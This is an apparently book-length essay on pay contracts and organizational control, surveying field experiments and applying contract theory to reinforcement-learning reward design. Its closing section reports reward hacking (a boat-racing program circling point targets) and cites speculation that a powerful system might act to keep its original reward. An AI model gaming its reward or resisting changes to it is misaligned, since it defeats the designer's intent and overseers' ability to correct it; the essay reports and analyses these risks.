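In a laboratory, researchers can decide which employers are able to monitor their workers, so they don't have to worry that something else affects both the ability to monitor and the choice of pay plan. Eisenhardt summarizes a 1988 experiment of this kind by Conlon and Parks, who studied pairs of principals and agents over several periods. Principals who could monitor their agents used less performance-based pay, as the theory predicts. The experiment also supported predictions about the influence of tradition.

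Parks and Conlon (1995), in *Compensation Contracts*, then varied how plentiful resources were as well as whether the principal could monitor. When resources were plentiful, principals and agents agreed on more outcome-based pay if the principal couldn't monitor, and the agents got a larger share of the pair's earnings. Both results fit a theory in which agents want extra pay for bearing risk, but both reversed when resources were scarce. Parks and Conlon concluded that the agency model applies only when resources are plentiful.

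One possible reason is that the contracts were negotiated. In the simplest agency models, the principal designs the contract and the agent accepts it if it is good enough. In a negotiation, the agent can push for a fixed wage, and he has more reason to do so when he expects poor results, because a share of them would be worth little. If so, scarcity would matter most for small firms in bad years, the same firms for which Eisenhardt expected risk to matter most.

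Experiments like these are a useful check on the surveys, but there are fairly few of them. *Experimental Evidence for Agency Models of Salesforce Compensation* (2000) reports three more and describes the empirical support for agency models as "sketchy", even though managers were already using decision tools built on them.

### Choosing a contract and choosing well

The surveys agree most on programmability and on how easy it is to watch people work. Employers do seem to rely more on salary where the work is simple and visible. This doesn't show that they are right to do so, because, as Eisenhardt's 1989 review points out, studies of this kind assume that employers choose efficiently and do not test this directly.

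Eisenhardt's 1985 paper relies on competition to explain why employers would end up with good pay plans. If shops with badly designed pay lose money and close, the plans that survive should be good ones. But a shop with a fine location or a popular brand can keep a poor pay plan for years. The 1988 result further weakens the argument, because if a chain's age affects how it pays people, competition has not removed old habits.

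The same assumption lies behind one of Eisenhardt's conclusions about the shops. Some psychologists argue that conspicuous rewards can reduce people's interest in work they already enjoy. She pointed out that the shops paid commission for the more interesting selling jobs, and concluded that this was a viable policy in specialty retailing. The shops were in business when she surveyed them, but she had no figures on whether they would have sold more, or kept their staff longer, if they had paid salaries.

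The four factors gave the wrong prediction for nine of Eisenhardt's shops. Six paid a salary where the factors predicted commission, and three did the reverse. If the theory identifies the efficient contract, these nine should on average have lower sales per employee or higher staff turnover than similar shops whose pay matched the prediction. Nine shops are too few for a convincing comparison, and some may have had good reasons that the four factors left out, such as an owner who employs her relatives and trusts them to work without a commission. An employer who assigned pay plans to shops at random could find out how much difference the choice makes.

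## Experiments that paid for methods and for results

Researchers have run these experiments in clinics and schools, assigning contracts at random and comparing the results. Economists who study health and education call what the agent does an input and the result an output, so input pay is a behavior-based contract and output pay is an outcome-based one.

### Maternity clinics in Karnataka

*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) compared the two contracts among private maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, in southern India. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, reports in its summary, *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, that the researchers offered 38 of the 135 providers an input contract and 53 an output contract. The other 44 formed a comparison group and received no incentive.

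The input contract paid providers for giving more care during pregnancy, childbirth and the period afterwards than a baseline the researchers had set in advance. The output contract paid them for reducing three major causes of mothers' deaths below a baseline: postpartum hemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure) and sepsis. It also paid a bonus if none of the provider's newborn patients died. Each contract covered all the main parts of maternity care, so that providers would not neglect one part to earn money from another. Either could pay up to about $2,700, slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist doctor's salary in the state.

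Every provider, including those in the comparison group, received guidelines on good maternity care from the World Health Organization and the Indian government. The researchers therefore knew much of the method and had shared it with the providers.

About a year later, the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 mothers who had recently given birth. The chance of a hemorrhage was 8.4 percentage points lower under the input contract and 7.4 points lower under the output contract, reductions of 23 and 20 percent from an implied rate of about 37 percent in the comparison group. J-PAL suggests that the results were close because both groups did similar things, such as using more of the medicines that reduce bleeding. The comparison providers had read the same guidelines, but that had not been enough to make them follow the method as closely.

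The contracts differed much more in cost. The average provider earned $252 under the input contract and $1,033 under the output contract, or about $30 and $140, respectively, for each percentage point off the hemorrhage rate. J-PAL concludes that paying for inputs was more cost-effective. But the researchers chose the rates, and a smaller payment for each hemorrhage avoided might have worked as well. These figures also leave out the cost of finding out what providers did and how their patients fared, which Eisenhardt's comparison would include.

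Neither contract reduced sepsis, possibly because 99 percent of comparison providers already used gloves. Neither reduced pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths, over which providers have less control. Providers generally thought that deaths in the weeks after birth depended on the people caring for the baby at home, and those on output contracts may have concentrated on bleeding for that reason. A bonus for a result gives agents little reason to act if they don't believe they can affect that result.

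The contracts also seem to have suited different providers. Under input pay, providers with and without advanced training did equally well. Under output pay, hemorrhage fell by 11 points more among providers who had medical degrees with training in obstetrics than among the others. If half of the providers on output contracts had that training, an average reduction of 7.4 points would mean a reduction of about 13 points for them and only 2 for the rest. The better-trained providers also seem to have been more likely to try new ways to deliver care under output pay than under input pay. Input contracts paid only for care already on their list, so they could not have rewarded providers for trying something new.

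Prendergast's theory predicts this for an agent who knows something the principal doesn't, but the evidence is limited. The researchers randomly assigned contracts but not training, and the comparison divides 53 providers into two small groups. Mohanan and colleagues wrote in an earlier version that providers with advanced qualifications performed better under output incentives, but in the published abstract they wrote only that these providers may have.

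The main result changed as the work went on. *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, a summary by the funding body 3ie, reports that input contracts reduced hemorrhage by 28 percent and that output contracts had no such effect. The published results show that input contracts cost less, but it is less certain that the two kinds of contract work equally well.

The researchers also gave the providers a personality test. Output pay reduced hemorrhage by 13.3 points among the less conscientious providers, who usually perform worse, and had no effect among the more conscientious, possibly because they were already following the guidelines. If so, the output contract worked partly by getting people to use a method they already knew, though this comparison also depends on small groups.

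### Paying pupils in three cities

Schoolchildren are less likely than doctors to know how to produce the result wanted from them. For *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer (2011) ran experiments in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago, with about 27,000 pupils and $9.4 million in payments. In each city he chose at random which of the volunteering schools would pay their pupils.

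The Dallas program paid second graders $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester, if they scored at least 80 percent on a short computer quiz about the book. This was pay for an input, since reading was a means to better test scores. The New York program paid fourth graders up to $25 and seventh graders up to $50 for their scores on each of ten tests during the year. The Chicago program paid ninth graders every five weeks for their grades in five courses, at $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C, and held back half of the money until graduation.

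Fryer then compared pupils' scores on separate tests that they were not paid for. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.15 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

| | Dallas | New York, grade 4 | New York, grade 7 | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for | Books read | Test scores | Test scores | Course grades |
| Average earned | $14 | $139 | $232 | $696 |
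| Effect on reading | 0.012 | −0.026 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| Effect on math | 0.079 | 0.062 | −0.031 | −0.010 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. Fryer designed the experiments to detect effects of 0.15 or more, and he points out that much smaller gains would have justified the low cost. The experiments are therefore better evidence that pay did not greatly raise achievement than that it had no effect.

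Payments did little to improve even the results they rewarded. New York's seventh graders scored 0.115 standard deviations lower on the paid year-end math test than pupils in schools without payments. In Chicago, grades rose by 0.093 standard deviations and pupils passed about half a course more, but both gains were only marginally significant. Fryer found little sign that payment made pupils less interested in their work, but notes that a program with so little effect is a weak test of whether it does.

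Dallas was the exception. Among pupils who took the reading test in English, those in the paying schools scored 0.173 standard deviations higher, which is unlikely to be chance. Among pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, those in the paying schools scored 0.118 lower, which could easily be chance. The bilingual pupils had read more, about 15 books compared with 10 for the others. Fryer suspects that reading in English interfered with their schooling, 90 percent of which was in Spanish, but says that only another experiment could confirm this. If he is right, the bilingual pupils did what the program specified and checked, but it was the wrong method for them.

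### Why pay for scores did so little

Fryer suggests that the pupils did not know how to turn effort into scores. To earn the reward in New York, a child had to know how to raise a test score or know someone who could help, whereas in Dallas it was enough to know how to read a book.

His best evidence comes from New York, where seven researchers followed 12 pupils and their families and observed 10 classrooms. The pupils were excited about the money. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. After each test, the researchers asked pupils what they could do to earn more next time. All of them found this hard to answer and suggested things like reading the test questions more carefully. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help, though one girl said a tutor would be nice.

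Twelve pupils is a small sample, and pupils asked right after a test are likely to talk about taking tests. Still, a pupil who knew that homework would help but could not make himself do it would probably have mentioned it. The Chicago results also partly fit Fryer's explanation, because grades rose a little and pupils probably know better how to raise a grade than how to raise a test score.

One of the three other explanations he considers is that pupils may know what to do but lack the self-control to study now for money later. The Dallas quizzes gave them quick feedback on each book, which could have helped. But the Dallas program paid out only three times a year, while Chicago's paid half the money every five weeks. If impatience for cash were the main problem, Chicago's should have had the advantage.

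Another possibility is that effort raises scores only when combined with good teaching or help at home, which pupils don't control. Fryer looked for evidence of this by grouping New York pupils by how much their teachers usually raised scores. In fourth-grade math, the payments had a larger effect for pupils with better teachers (0.135 standard deviations against 0.046), but in seventh-grade math the pattern reversed.

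Finally, pupils may have thought that scores depended too much on luck. The New York tests adapted to each pupil's answers, so a child who was doing well soon met questions on material the class had not covered. Some pupils complained to their teachers about this. Fryer finds it puzzling that pupils would refuse to study for this reason if they knew that studying raises scores on average. If they didn't know it, this explanation is the same as his own.

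All these explanations rely on comparisons between cities that differed in many ways besides the contract, including the pupils' ages, the tests and the amounts of money. Fryer wrote in the abstract of his 2010 working paper that incentives raised achievement when they rewarded inputs but were not effective when tied to output. In the 2011 article, he called his discussion of the differences speculative and asked readers not to draw general conclusions. His data support this more cautious version better.

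### Two contracts for the same lessons

Sarojini Hirshleifer's *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (2021) removed most of these differences by testing both contracts on the same lessons. Hirshleifer randomly assigned whole classrooms of schoolchildren in India to three groups, all using the same math software. One group could earn rewards for effort on learning activities, another could earn them for test performance, and a control group could earn neither.

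*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* reports in its abstract that pupils rewarded for effort scored 0.58 standard deviations above the control group and 0.34 above pupils rewarded for test performance, so the test reward must have raised scores by about 0.24. The effort reward was about twice as cost-effective, and it made pupils work harder on the learning activity.

This experiment is the strongest evidence for paying pupils for inputs, because the pupils, the lessons and the final test were the same whichever reward they could earn. It is weaker evidence that pupils don't know what will raise their scores. Children using the software probably understood that the exercises would help them on the test, and the test reward did raise their scores. The effort reward could have worked better because it gave them a reason to do each exercise now, in which case the problem would be self-control.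 This is also a single experiment with one program, and a teacher with worse software could pay for just as much effort and get much less learning.

In *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives*, Fryer and Holden (2012) modeled a principal who knows how actions lead to results and an agent who doesn't, but who learns over time by making an effort and observing what happens. They tested the model with an experiment in fifty Houston schools that paid pupils, parents and teachers for specific inputs.

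In the February 2013 version, Fryer and Holden changed the assumption so that neither side knows how actions lead to results. The new model predicts that a payment can later reduce a student's effort. Suppose a girl believes an hour of math practice will raise her score by 4 points. A payment persuades her to practice, and her score rises by 1 point. She concludes she is worse at math than she thought, and she may now practice less than she would have if nobody had paid her.

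Fryer and Holden wrote that the Houston data were consistent with the main predictions of both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether its designers knew the method. It also had no group that earned money for scores, so it does not compare the two contracts. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012) describes a program in Washington, D.C., that paid pupils for several inputs and has the same limitation.

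### Who knows the method

Together, these experiments suggest that a principal should consider what the agent knows as well as what she knows herself. The table assumes that she can check behavior and measure results at a reasonable cost.

| | Agent knows the method | Agent does not know the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal knows the method** | Either contract can work, so choose the cheaper one, which will often be pay for behavior (Karnataka providers and the treatment of bleeding) | Pay for behavior, or teach the method first (Dallas pupils who took the English test; probably New York pupils; possibly Hirshleifer's pupils) |
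| **Principal does not know the method** | Pay for results (possibly the Karnataka providers with advanced training) | Neither contract is reliable, so pay for trying out methods and measure what happens (possibly bilingual pupils in Dallas) |

When the principal and the agent both know the method, the agent needs only a reason to use it. In Karnataka, paying for inputs provided that reason at a quarter of the cost of paying for outcomes. In such cases, the principal can rely on Eisenhardt's comparison of costs.

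When only the principal knows which method works, paying for results gives the agent a reason to look for a method but no help in finding one. The New York program seems to have done this, although it is unclear whether Fryer's team knew how to raise seventh-grade math scores, because they didn't test a method there. In the earlier shop example, too, an owner who probably knows the right method should prescribe it if her manager would have to guess.

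Teaching agents a method may cost less than checking their behavior for years. The Karnataka researchers gave everyone guidelines before paying anyone, but the comparison group's results suggest that agents who have learned a method may still need a reason to use it. A principal may therefore have to pay for both the teaching and the work.

When only the agent knows what to do, the principal should pay for results, as in Prendergast's Armenian project. The Karnataka providers with advanced training may be an example, though an imperfect one, because the researchers knew how to prevent much of the bleeding. These providers probably knew the guidelines and also something about their own patients.

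Rewards are hardest to design when nobody knows which methods work. Paying for results can still work if the agent can easily make many attempts and quickly see how each one turned out, as a learning system often can. A pupil who takes ten tests a year cannot find a good method this way, and Fryer and Holden's later model suggests that early disappointment could make him give up. Whoever sets the rewards can instead pay people to try particular methods, without penalizing failure, and compare the results.

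An agent's place in the table can also change. Once a pupil has worked out how to study, it is worth paying them for scores the following year, even though doing so would have done little good before. A principal can check for this change by asking agents how they would get a better result, as Fryer's team did, and judging whether the methods they describe would work.

Ouchi's table doesn't make these distinctions because it covers only what the manager knows. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care*, began from a similar position, that input pay is best when the principal knows how productive each input is and can verify its use, and that output pay may be better otherwise. Adding the agent's knowledge changes the advice in both columns of Ouchi's table. When both kinds of control are available, Ouchi recommends the cheaper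 one, but this is safe only if the agent also knows the process. He recommends output control when the manager can measure output but doesn't know the process, but this will do little if the agent doesn't know the process either.

Ouchi had some reason to leave the agent out. The owner of the fashion boutique in his example can hire buyers who have done well elsewhere and replace a buyer whose markdowns are too high for several seasons. Measuring output helps her find someone who knows how to choose dresses, even if she can't explain how it is done. A school cannot replace its pupils with others who already know how to study, so it has to teach them or pay them for steps it has good reason to believe will work.

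## When neither the method nor the result can be judged

Neither contract suits the managers of Ouchi's research laboratory. Paying for behavior would mean enforcing steps that nobody has reason to trust, and paying for results would leave them with nothing to base pay on for most of a scientist's career. Ouchi's solution, the clan, is to shape what the scientist wants, so that the company can pay him a salary and leave him to do the work.

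### How a clan works

Ouchi describes two ways an organization can get the behavior it needs. It can search for people who already have the right skills and values, which costs more in searching and wages. Or it can hire people who don't and pay for a system to instruct, monitor and correct them, which costs more in supervisors. Supervisors who can't tell good work from bad are not worth paying for, so the organization has to rely on selection and training.

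Ouchi's main example of this kind of training is the hospital. Doctors and nurses spend years learning values as well as skills, and the people who certify them vouch for their integrity as well as their technique. In a laboratory, seminars and publication continue the training. Colleagues at a seminar can't tell whether a project will lead to a product, but they can see whether the speaker takes awkward evidence seriously, and give or withhold their respect accordingly. Ouchi thinks such rituals reward attitudes that are likely to lead to success and remind everyone what they are trying to achieve, even if they can't tell whether they are achieving it.

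A clan needs all the social agreement that a market and a bureaucracy need, as well as shared values and beliefs. Its members learn what to do from traditions, which are harder to pick up than prices or rules. A new U.S. senator needs years to learn the Senate's traditions, whereas a newcomer to a company can read its accounts in his first week. Once learned, though, traditions can guide people in situations that no rule covers. Ouchi says that someone who has absorbed them has something like a theory of how the organization should work, and can deduce from it what to do.

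Ouchi's best example of what a clan can achieve is a type of lending society that provided Chinese and Japanese immigrants in America with money to start businesses. These societies made loans that any bank would have considered far too risky, and didn't even state the interest rate. They could do this because only people born into the community could join, so the members knew a great deal about each borrower and had family ties to him.

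Members of a clan judge one another by small signs that close coworkers notice, but they can't turn those signs into a measure that would settle an argument about pay. Ouchi says that Japanese firms often avoided such arguments by basing pay on length of service and number of dependents, which are easy to check.

A clan is expensive to build, and high turnover makes it more expensive and harder to maintain. In an invented example, a laboratory can either spend $60,000 to find and train a scientist who needs no supervision, or choose less carefully and spend $10,000 a year on supervision. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, the average scientist stays ten years, so careful selection costs $6,000 per year of work. If a quarter leave each year, the average stay is four years and careful selection costs $15,000 per year, more than supervision. Higher turnover also leaves more of the staff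 still learning the clan's traditions. If that takes three years, they make up about 27 percent of the staff when a tenth leave each year, and about 58 percent when a quarter do. Ouchi thought that turnover and mixed backgrounds made clans all but infeasible as the main form of control in modern organizations.

Close supervision can also damage the commitment that a clan relies on. Ouchi expects people who feel constantly checked to do only what the rules require, which means they need even more checking. But a clan with no checks cannot protect itself from a member who exploits it, and it can move far from its goals before anyone corrects it.

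Shared values also don't show which method works. The doctors who bled feverish patients had long training and a strong professional culture, and most of them sincerely wanted their patients to recover. A clan makes agents want to do good work, but they may still not know how. The variety of methods that Ouchi expects a clan to tolerate helps only if someone eventually finds out which one worked.

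He also has to assume that the organization knows which attitudes lead to success. If nobody can judge the work, this is hard to check, and ambitious people will learn to display whatever attitudes get them promoted. A committee that rewards enthusiasm at seminars could then encourage the same maladaptive behavior that Ouchi expected from imprecise measurement.

Training people in a company's values also raises a moral problem. Ouchi sees nothing wrong with choosing people who already share those values. But a middle-aged employee with few other job options may have to change his values to keep his income. Ouchi considers this a real threat to individual freedom where managers have autocratic power.

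When people's goals conflict as well, even a clan fails. Ouchi speculated that control might then be purely ceremonial. His example is a school system, which survives because society accepts its purpose, whether or not anyone can show that the schools achieve it.

### Drug research as a test

If Ouchi is right about research, firms should gain little from supervising their scientists closely or rewarding them for results. Laura Cardinal tested a similar idea in *Technological Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001), a study of 57 drug companies. She looked at behavior control, output control and what she called input control, which concerns who works in the laboratory. She counted new drugs as radical innovations and enhancements of existing drugs as incremental ones.

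All three kinds of control were associated with more radical innovation, and input and output control were also associated with more incremental innovation. These results contradicted the theory and Cardinal's own hypotheses. The most surprising result was that behavior control helped with new drugs, where the right method should be hardest to specify, while she reported no such benefit for enhancements.

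*Pursuing Product Modifications and New Products* (Cardinal, 1991), which seems to report an earlier stage of the same project, shows more clearly what these controls consisted of. Cardinal began with 154 American drug companies that did their own research and obtained complete questionnaires from 45. The directors of research described how they had run their laboratories from 1979 to 1983. She then counted each firm's new drugs and modifications from 1984 to 1988.

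| Type of control | Went with more new drugs and modifications | No statistically significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | More scientific specialties, less concentration in a few of them, more schooling and outside professional contact | |
| **Behavior** | More record-keeping, more frequent appraisals | Centralized decisions, precise written rules |
| **Output** | More emphasis on the quantity of results, more public recognition for achievement | Specific goals |

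Much of this is compatible with Ouchi. He expects a laboratory to control its work by hiring people with long schooling who keep in touch with their profession. Public recognition is close to his ceremonies, although Cardinal classed it as a reward for results. Her behavior controls also mix things that require knowledge of the method with things that don't. A manager can insist that a chemist write down every experiment without knowing how to discover a drug. Without that knowledge, the manager can't write precise rules for discovering one, and precise rules were among the controls that had no reliable relationship to innovation.

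Ouchi was wary of strong output control in a laboratory, yet the firms that stressed the quantity of results in appraisals and rewards produced more new drugs. This finding is harder to reconcile with his view, as is the 2001 result for output control.

One explanation is that Cardinal compared whole firms, whereas Ouchi was concerned with how to decide which scientist to encourage. Suppose a project has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug within five years in an ordinary laboratory and a 10 percent chance in an excellent one. A scientist with one project will probably fail in either, so his result is very little evidence of his ability. But with 100 projects, the ordinary laboratory would produce about 5 drugs and the excellent one about 10, and the ordinary one would reach 10 by luck only about 3 times in 100. The head of a large company can therefore judge a laboratory by its results,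 even though the laboratory's director can't judge each scientist that way.

The studies have weaknesses. Firms in the 1991 sample had between 11 and 31,500 employees, and large firms probably keep more records, hold more appraisals and produce more drugs, even if the records and appraisals don't help them develop drugs. The 1991 paper mentions no adjustment for size. The sample had only about 39 new drugs in total, an average of 0.87 per firm, and one firm had 11 of them. The directors answered from memory, and firms that had closed were left out, so any that kept careful records and still failed would be missing.

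*Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes* (Sihag and Rijsdijk, 2018) makes a broader comparison, combining 120 samples from 108 studies. It reports correlations corrected for unreliable measurement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across all the studies, performance correlated 0.24 with outcome control, 0.26 with behavior control and 0.32 with clan control, which included selection and training as well as shared values. The correlations for four kinds of work were as follows.

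| Kind of work | Outcome control | Behavior control | Clan control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product development | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Information systems development | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Sales | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Human resource management | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Behavior control had its smallest effect in new product development, where the true effect could be zero. This matches the prediction in Ouchi's table but differs from Cardinal's result for new drugs. But outcome control and clan control each worked about as well in product development as in sales, where managers can count results. Only the differences for behavior control were statistically significant. Sihag and Rijsdijk concluded that clan control is more than a fallback for work that nobody can measure.

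They may be right, but their measures of clan control make it look stronger than it is. One study in their sample asked whether the team had a strong community feeling, and people on a successful project are likely to say yes. Most of the studies also relied on people's own reports of performance. Sihag and Rijsdijk found similar correlations in studies that followed organizations over time, which is some evidence that control came before success.

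### Whether one control replaces another

Ouchi's table suggests choosing a control for each kind of task, but most organizations use several at once. Eisenhardt thought supervision and commission could replace each other, while Ouchi and Maguire thought behavior and output control served different purposes. The disagreement matters for work like research, where a principal has two weak controls and needs to know whether using both is worth the expense.

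Two controls are substitutes if each adds less when the other is already in place, and complements if each adds more. A supervisor who already knows that a salesperson works hard may gain little by also paying him commission, so supervision and commission would be substitutes. They would be complements if commission gave him a reason to work and supervision stopped him from misleading customers. People who share a manager's aims may tell her honestly what they have been doing, which would make watching them more useful. But they may also take being watched as a sign of distrust and become less committed.

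In *Formal and Informal Control as Complement or Substitute*, Kreutzer, Cardinal and colleagues (2016) studied 184 teams working on strategic initiatives in several industries and countries. Their results supported the view that formal and informal control are complements, each strengthening the other's effect on performance.

Sihag and Rijsdijk reached the same conclusion for outcome, behavior and clan control, but their test can't establish it. Few of the studies they collected had measured what happens when an organization uses two controls together, so they used an indirect method. They estimated the direct effect of each control on performance and then added an indirect effect through the controls that tend to accompany it. For outcome control, the direct effect was 0.10 and the total was

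0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22) ≈ 0.23,

where 0.53 and 0.37 are its correlations with behavior and clan control, and 0.10 and 0.22 are their direct effects. Because the total was larger than the direct effect, they called the controls complements.

But the total will be larger whenever organizations that use one control tend to use the others and those others are correlated with better performance. The total is nearly equal to the simple correlation of 0.24 between outcome control and performance. The test can even give the wrong answer. For example, suppose 100 firms use commission, supervision, both or neither.

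| | Firms | Performance score |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 40 | 50 |
| **Commission only** | 10 | 55 |
| **Supervision only** | 10 | 55 |
| **Both** | 40 | 57 |

The two controls are substitutes, since each adds 5 points alone but only 2 when the firm already has the other. A model that gives each control a single fixed effect would estimate that effect at 3.5 points. The correlation between the controls is 0.6, so the total effect under Sihag and Rijsdijk's method is 3.5 + (0.6 × 3.5) = 5.6. Because this is larger than 3.5, they would count as complements under this method.

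Sihag and Rijsdijk's results show that organizations often combine controls, and that on average each of the three is associated with better performance even after accounting for the other two. This is a reason not to drop one control merely because another is available. The results don't show that adding a second control makes the first work better, and the relationships varied so much among studies that any of the three could be associated with worse performance in some settings. When Sihag and Rijsdijk looked only at how well people coordinated and shared information, the direct effect of outcome control was negative.

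Managers do not necessarily turn to clan control when behavior and outcome control fail. Kirsch found that its use in software projects was unrelated to how well the sponsor knew the work or could measure it.

### What a principal can do

A principal in this position can first look for a better measure, because one that works would let her use an ordinary contract. She may have been judging too little work at a time. Even if one scientist's results over a year are mostly luck, his whole department's results over five years may not be. She can also use outsiders' judgment. Some drug companies have promoted researchers partly on their reputation among scientists elsewhere, who can judge better than a manager whether research is sound. But researchers may then choose problems that impress other scientists over problems that lead to drugs.

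She can also divide the work so that she can judge part of it. Ouchi notes that many large firms have reorganized into divisions independent enough to have their own measurable results, and that the gains often outweigh the cost of duplicating departments. In a laboratory, a manager can't tell whether a scientist is asking the right question, but a colleague can check whether he ran the experiment he described and whether his notes would let someone else repeat it. The manager can make good notes a condition of the job and leave the choice of question to him. If she paid a large bonus for good notes instead, he might write excellent notes on trivial experiments, much as the camera salesperson pushed accessories on customers instead of advising them.

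If no part of the work can be judged soon enough, choosing the right person matters more. It may take twenty years to judge a discovery, but the discoveries a fifty-year-old scientist made twenty years ago can be judged now. His record is better evidence than his enthusiasm at an interview. Younger candidates have no such record, so the principal might choose those who have done well on problems with known answers, then train them to test ideas quickly and abandon the bad ones. This would be more useful than teaching them a method that nobody has reason to trust.

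Finally, she can pay a salary and accept that some people will do little. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally able scientists, and two of them would do nothing on a salary, so the laboratory gets the work of eight. If the director introduces a bonus for published papers, all ten work, but each spends 30 percent of his time on papers whose only value is to earn the bonus. The laboratory publishes more but gets the useful work of only seven. In general, the salary is better when the share of effort that the bonus would divert is larger than the share of people who would do nothing without it.

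The director can estimate both shares, though she can't measure either exactly. She could review what a few people have done over several months, and ask scientists in laboratories that pay for papers how they spend their time. If she chooses salaries, she should decide in advance how much money and how many years she will risk, and then have outsiders review the whole laboratory at the end.

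## Applying the conditions to a reward function

The standard advice for designing reward functions is to reward results. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto say the designer should use the reward to communicate what she wants done, not how to do it. A chess program, for example, should earn a reward only for winning. If the designer also rewarded it for capturing pieces or controlling the center of the board, it might find a way to capture pieces and lose the game.

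The designer in this example is right that capturing pieces usually helps a player win, but the program could learn to seek out the exceptions. She also has little need to reward captures, because the result of a chess game is easy to measure and a program can play a great many games.

Sutton and Barto think the designer's knowledge of how to do the task belongs in the learner's starting policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, or in its starting estimates of how good each situation is. The learner can then revise what she got wrong, which it has no reason to do if the mistake is in the reward.

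Whether part of a reward concerns how the task is done or its result depends on what the designer wants. The same chapter describes a robot arm that earns a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little for jerky movements. The penalty concerns the way the arm moves, but smooth movement is part of the result if the designer wants it for its own sake.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

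*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects reward design with the economics of contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave out most circumstances. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten.

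Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. The designer can't think of every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. She also cares about some things that no one knows how to train a program to do, much as courts can't verify some promises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so the designer's task is to find the best imperfect reward.

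The conditions that Ouchi and Eisenhardt set for contracts can be turned into questions about a reward function.

| Condition for a contract | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the transformation process | Do attempts that include this step succeed more often, and can an attempt succeed without it? |
| Programmable, observable behavior | Can she write a check for the step that agrees with expert judgment? |
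| Measurable outcome | Can she score the final result in time to train on it, and does the score track what she wants? |
| Outcome uncertainty | How much does the score vary when the behavior stays the same? |
| Conflict between goals | What behavior would score well and still disappoint her? |
| The agent's own knowledge | How often does the learner already succeed? |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focus mainly on the measured result. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's work on agents with several tasks to a self-driving car. Rewarding the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing is fairly easy, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is difficult. A strong reward for fast arrival may therefore make the car less accommodating to other drivers, so the designer may do better to weaken that reward, and sometimes she should leave out an easily measured result altogether.

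They also consider the equivalent of selling a firm to its manager, which gives him a reason to care about everything that affects its profit. A program that tags photographs on a social network could earn rewards for the size of the network or its advertising revenue as well as for correct tags. This would bring the reward closer to what the company values, but one tag has almost no effect on advertising revenue, so the program would have great trouble learning which tags were good.

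### Where the analogy breaks

A designer can usually record everything a program does, whereas the foreman in Ouchi's warehouse could watch only some of the pickers. This removes much of the cost of an information system, but not the cost of judging what the record contains. If a program makes a million attempts of twenty steps each, no one can read them all, so the designer has to write an automatic check or train another program to judge the steps, and either can be wrong.

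A program also needs no extra pay for bearing risk, which removes one of the costs of paying for results in the earlier shop example. Luck still affects results, so the designer needs more attempts to tell which way of working is better. If one succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, it takes roughly 200 attempts at each before the gap is twice its sampling error. When attempts are easy to run, this is a small burden, which favors rewarding the outcome.

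Gaps in a reward rule matter more for machines than for people. OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle around targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it moves across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will ignore the vase, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she might have to pay for breaking it or lose her job, and because she would feel bad about it. Human contracts rely on implied terms like these to fill their gaps.

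Adding a penalty for disturbing the room would not fully replace these terms. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the robot should knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will require programs that can consult outside norms to work out what a reward omits. Language models trained on large amounts of human writing have probably learned many of those norms, but a strong enough reward could still teach the models to violate them.

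Effort doesn't limit a program the way it limits a person, either. The camera salesperson in the earlier example stopped asking friends to make fake purchases once it became too tiring. A program that finds a trick can repeat it until training ends, so exploiting a small gap in the rule can come to dominate its behavior.

The biggest difference is that a learning system has to learn the task from its reward, whereas a contract gives a competent agent a reason to do work it already knows how to do. Like the New York pupils whom Fryer paid for test scores, a learning system may start with no idea how to do the work. Suppose a task takes five correct steps in a row and a beginner gets each right one time in ten. It will succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts, and has only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at all in 10,000. Until it succeeds, an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn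 from. If the designer rewards each correct step, it receives its first reward after about ten attempts.

Reddy and colleagues ran into this problem in 2016 when they trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider didn't learn successfully in flights of realistic length. It learned best when they rewarded it at every moment for a combination of the speed and acceleration of the rising air around it. This is a process reward, which goes against the textbook advice. They found it by trying several rewards and judging each by how high the glider climbed.

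Designers can also undo their mistakes more easily than employers. A company that has taught its staff to chase the wrong bonus is left with the habits they formed and may have to negotiate a new contract, while a designer can discard the trained program and start again from an earlier copy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a more powerful system might act strategically to keep its original reward, which would make the reward harder to change.

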